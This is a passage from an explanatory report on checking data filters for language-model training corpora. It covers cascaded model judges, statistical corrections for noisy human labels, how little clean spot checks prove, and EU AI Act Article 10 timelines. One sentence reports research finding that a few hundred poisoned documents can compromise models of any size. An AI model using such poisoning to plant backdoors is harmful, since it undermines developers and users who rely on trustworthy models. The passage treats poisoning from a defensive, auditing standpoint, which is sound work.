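A cheap model judges each case first. If its confidence is below its cut-off, the case goes to a stronger model with its own cut-off. If the strongest model's confidence is also below its cut-off, the case stays undecided.

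In Jung and colleagues' experiments, the method mathematically guaranteed the judges a 90% chance of meeting the target agreement on the cases they decided. On real chatbot conversations, they met an 85% target in 91% of the runs and decided 63% of the cases. When the researchers used the observed rate instead of the upper limit, GPT-4 met the target in only 54% of the runs.

The researchers also replaced the model's own confidence with an average of the probabilities it gave when prompted several times, each time with examples of a different person's choices. This roughly halved GPT-4's calibration error. The cases that the judges left undecided were also harder for people. Agreement among annotators averaged 82% on those cases, compared with 90% on the decided ones.

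The undecided cases are a problem at the scale of training data. If a judge left 37% of O'Brien and colleagues' 34.5 million flagged documents undecided, experts would have to read nearly 13 million. At a minute each, that would take one person more than 100 years of full-time work. A developer could instead remove them all, which would follow from the cost rule if misses are very harmful.

The guarantee covers agreement with human reviewers, not recall. This makes it of little use where harmful documents are rare, because a filter can agree with reviewers on almost every document and still miss most of the harmful ones. The guarantee also assumes that the 500 labelled cases resemble the rest. It still held when different chatbots had written the answers, but it may not hold for a corpus of web pages, which is much more varied.

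### Correcting the count with a random sample

Even a mediocre classifier can be part of an accurate estimate of how much harmful text a corpus contains. The developer runs the classifier on everything, has people label a random sample, and uses the difference between the two to correct the total:

corrected share = share flagged in the whole corpus + average of (human label − classifier label) in the sample

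Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier flags 2.0% of a million documents as harmful. In a random sample of 2,000, it flags 38 and people find 52 harmful ones. The difference is 14 documents, or 0.7% of the sample, so adding 0.7 percentage points to 2.0% gives an estimate that 2.7% of the corpus is harmful. The human labels alone would have given 2.6%. The corrected estimate is slightly higher because the classifier flagged a smaller share of the sample (1.9%) than of the corpus.

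A developer can check more documents near the cut-off than elsewhere, as long as every document has a known chance of selection and each checked document is weighted by the inverse of that chance. This method corrects only the total and doesn't identify which unchecked documents are mislabeled.

It also assumes that the people are right. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, deal with audits in which they aren't. Two people label the sample, and an expert reviews some of those documents, preferably more of the ones on which the two disagree. A statistical model learns to predict the expert's label from the two human labels, the classifier's score and other information. Each document in the sample then gets a corrected label:

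corrected label = m + (V/ρ) × (A − m)

The corrected label is m + (V/ρ)(A − m), where m is the predicted expert label, ρ is the chance that the expert reviews the document, V is 1 if the expert reviews it and 0 if not, and A is the expert's label. Suppose a document is harmful (A = 1), m is 0.2 and ρ is 0.25. If the expert reviews it, the corrected label is 0.2 + 4 × 0.8 = 3.4. Otherwise it stays at 0.2. Neither number makes sense as a label, but their average, weighted by the chance of review, is 0.25 × 3.4 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 1, which matches the expert's label. The average is correct for any value of m, so a poor prediction makes the estimate noisier without biasing it. These corrected labels then replace the human labels in the ordinary correction.

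Chew and Williams tested this on simulated data with known answers. When they estimated how common a category was, the ordinary correction with majority-vote labels gave 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 43–82% of the time. The new method's intervals contained it 94–95% of the time.

The difference was larger for estimates of how the category related to another feature, such as whether the editor who wrote a Wikipedia comment was logged in. For these estimates, the ordinary correction's intervals never contained the right value. A developer would need this kind of estimate to check whether toxic text is more common in one dialect than another. Using only the expert's labels also gave valid results, but the new method's typical error was 10–17% smaller when the other human labels were informative.

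The method treats the expert as correct, so it keeps any bias the expert has. It also requires a record of each item's chance of being selected for expert review, and that chance can never be zero. Google's procedure for ads would fail this condition because experts see only disputed pairs. Chew and Williams recommend that experts also review some cases on which the first two people agree, since those reviews are the only way to find errors in cases that look easy.

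In one set of simulations on datasets of 50,000 items, auditing 10–20% of the data (5,000–10,000 documents) worked well, with an expert reviewing 10–25% of the audited documents. Auditing 10% of a web corpus would be infeasible, but the number of audited documents usually matters more than their share of the total.

### How little a clean spot check proves

A developer might read a few thousand of the documents that the filter kept and stop checking if they all look harmless. If a share r of the kept documents is harmful, the chance of drawing n harmless ones in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. For 3,000 documents, this chance falls to 5% when r is about 0.1%. If all 3,000 are harmless, the developer can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about one in a thousand of the kept documents is harmful.

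Even a 0.1% rate can mean many harmful documents in a whole corpus. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list alone left about 375 million documents, and 0.1% of those is 375,000. To show that fewer than 1,000 harmful documents remained, someone would have to read more than 1.1 million documents without finding a harmful one. At a minute each, this would take one person over nine years, assuming they never overlooked anything.

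Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a few hundred malicious documents could compromise models of very different sizes, regardless of how much clean data the models trained on.

Reading the documents that scored just below the cut-off finds misses more efficiently than a random check, but can't replace it. If a developer reads 3,000 documents from the highest-scoring 1% of kept documents and finds them all clean, the upper limit on misses in that group is about 3,750. This sets no limit for the other 371 million documents, where the classifier may have given low scores to documents that should have been removed.

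### What EU law requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act covers the data behind high-risk AI systems, such as some used in employment and education. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires "data governance and management practices appropriate for the intended purpose". These must cover the origin of the data, operations such as labelling and cleaning, and what the developer assumes the data measure. Developers must also look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, and take appropriate measures against them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete".

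The article does not require a person to read the data, and it sets no error rate, acceptance threshold or audit sample size. A developer may therefore use any of the automated reviewers described so far, but has to be able to show that the result is good enough for the system's purpose. A filter like C4's word list would be hard to defend if it had removed 42% of the text in one dialect from a hiring tool's training data and nobody had checked.

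The article applies to high-risk systems, and the Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter, so the article doesn't directly govern a general web corpus such as FineWeb. Its wording leaves unclear how closely a company that builds a general model into a high-risk system must examine that model's pretraining data.

Article 10 doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it shortly before that date. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. One reason the regulation gives for its changes is that the technical standards for complying with the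 Act were late.

The same regulation makes it easier to check a filter for bias. Providers of high-risk systems could already, in exceptional cases, use sensitive personal data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. The regulation extends this permission to other AI systems and models, with the same safeguards.

Another of its provisions could affect image datasets sooner. According to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, the EU will ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent from 2 December 2026. The regulation expects providers of systems not intended to produce such images to take reasonable and adequate precautions, such as cleaning the data, training the model to refuse, or filtering its output. It lets providers decide how to clean the data.
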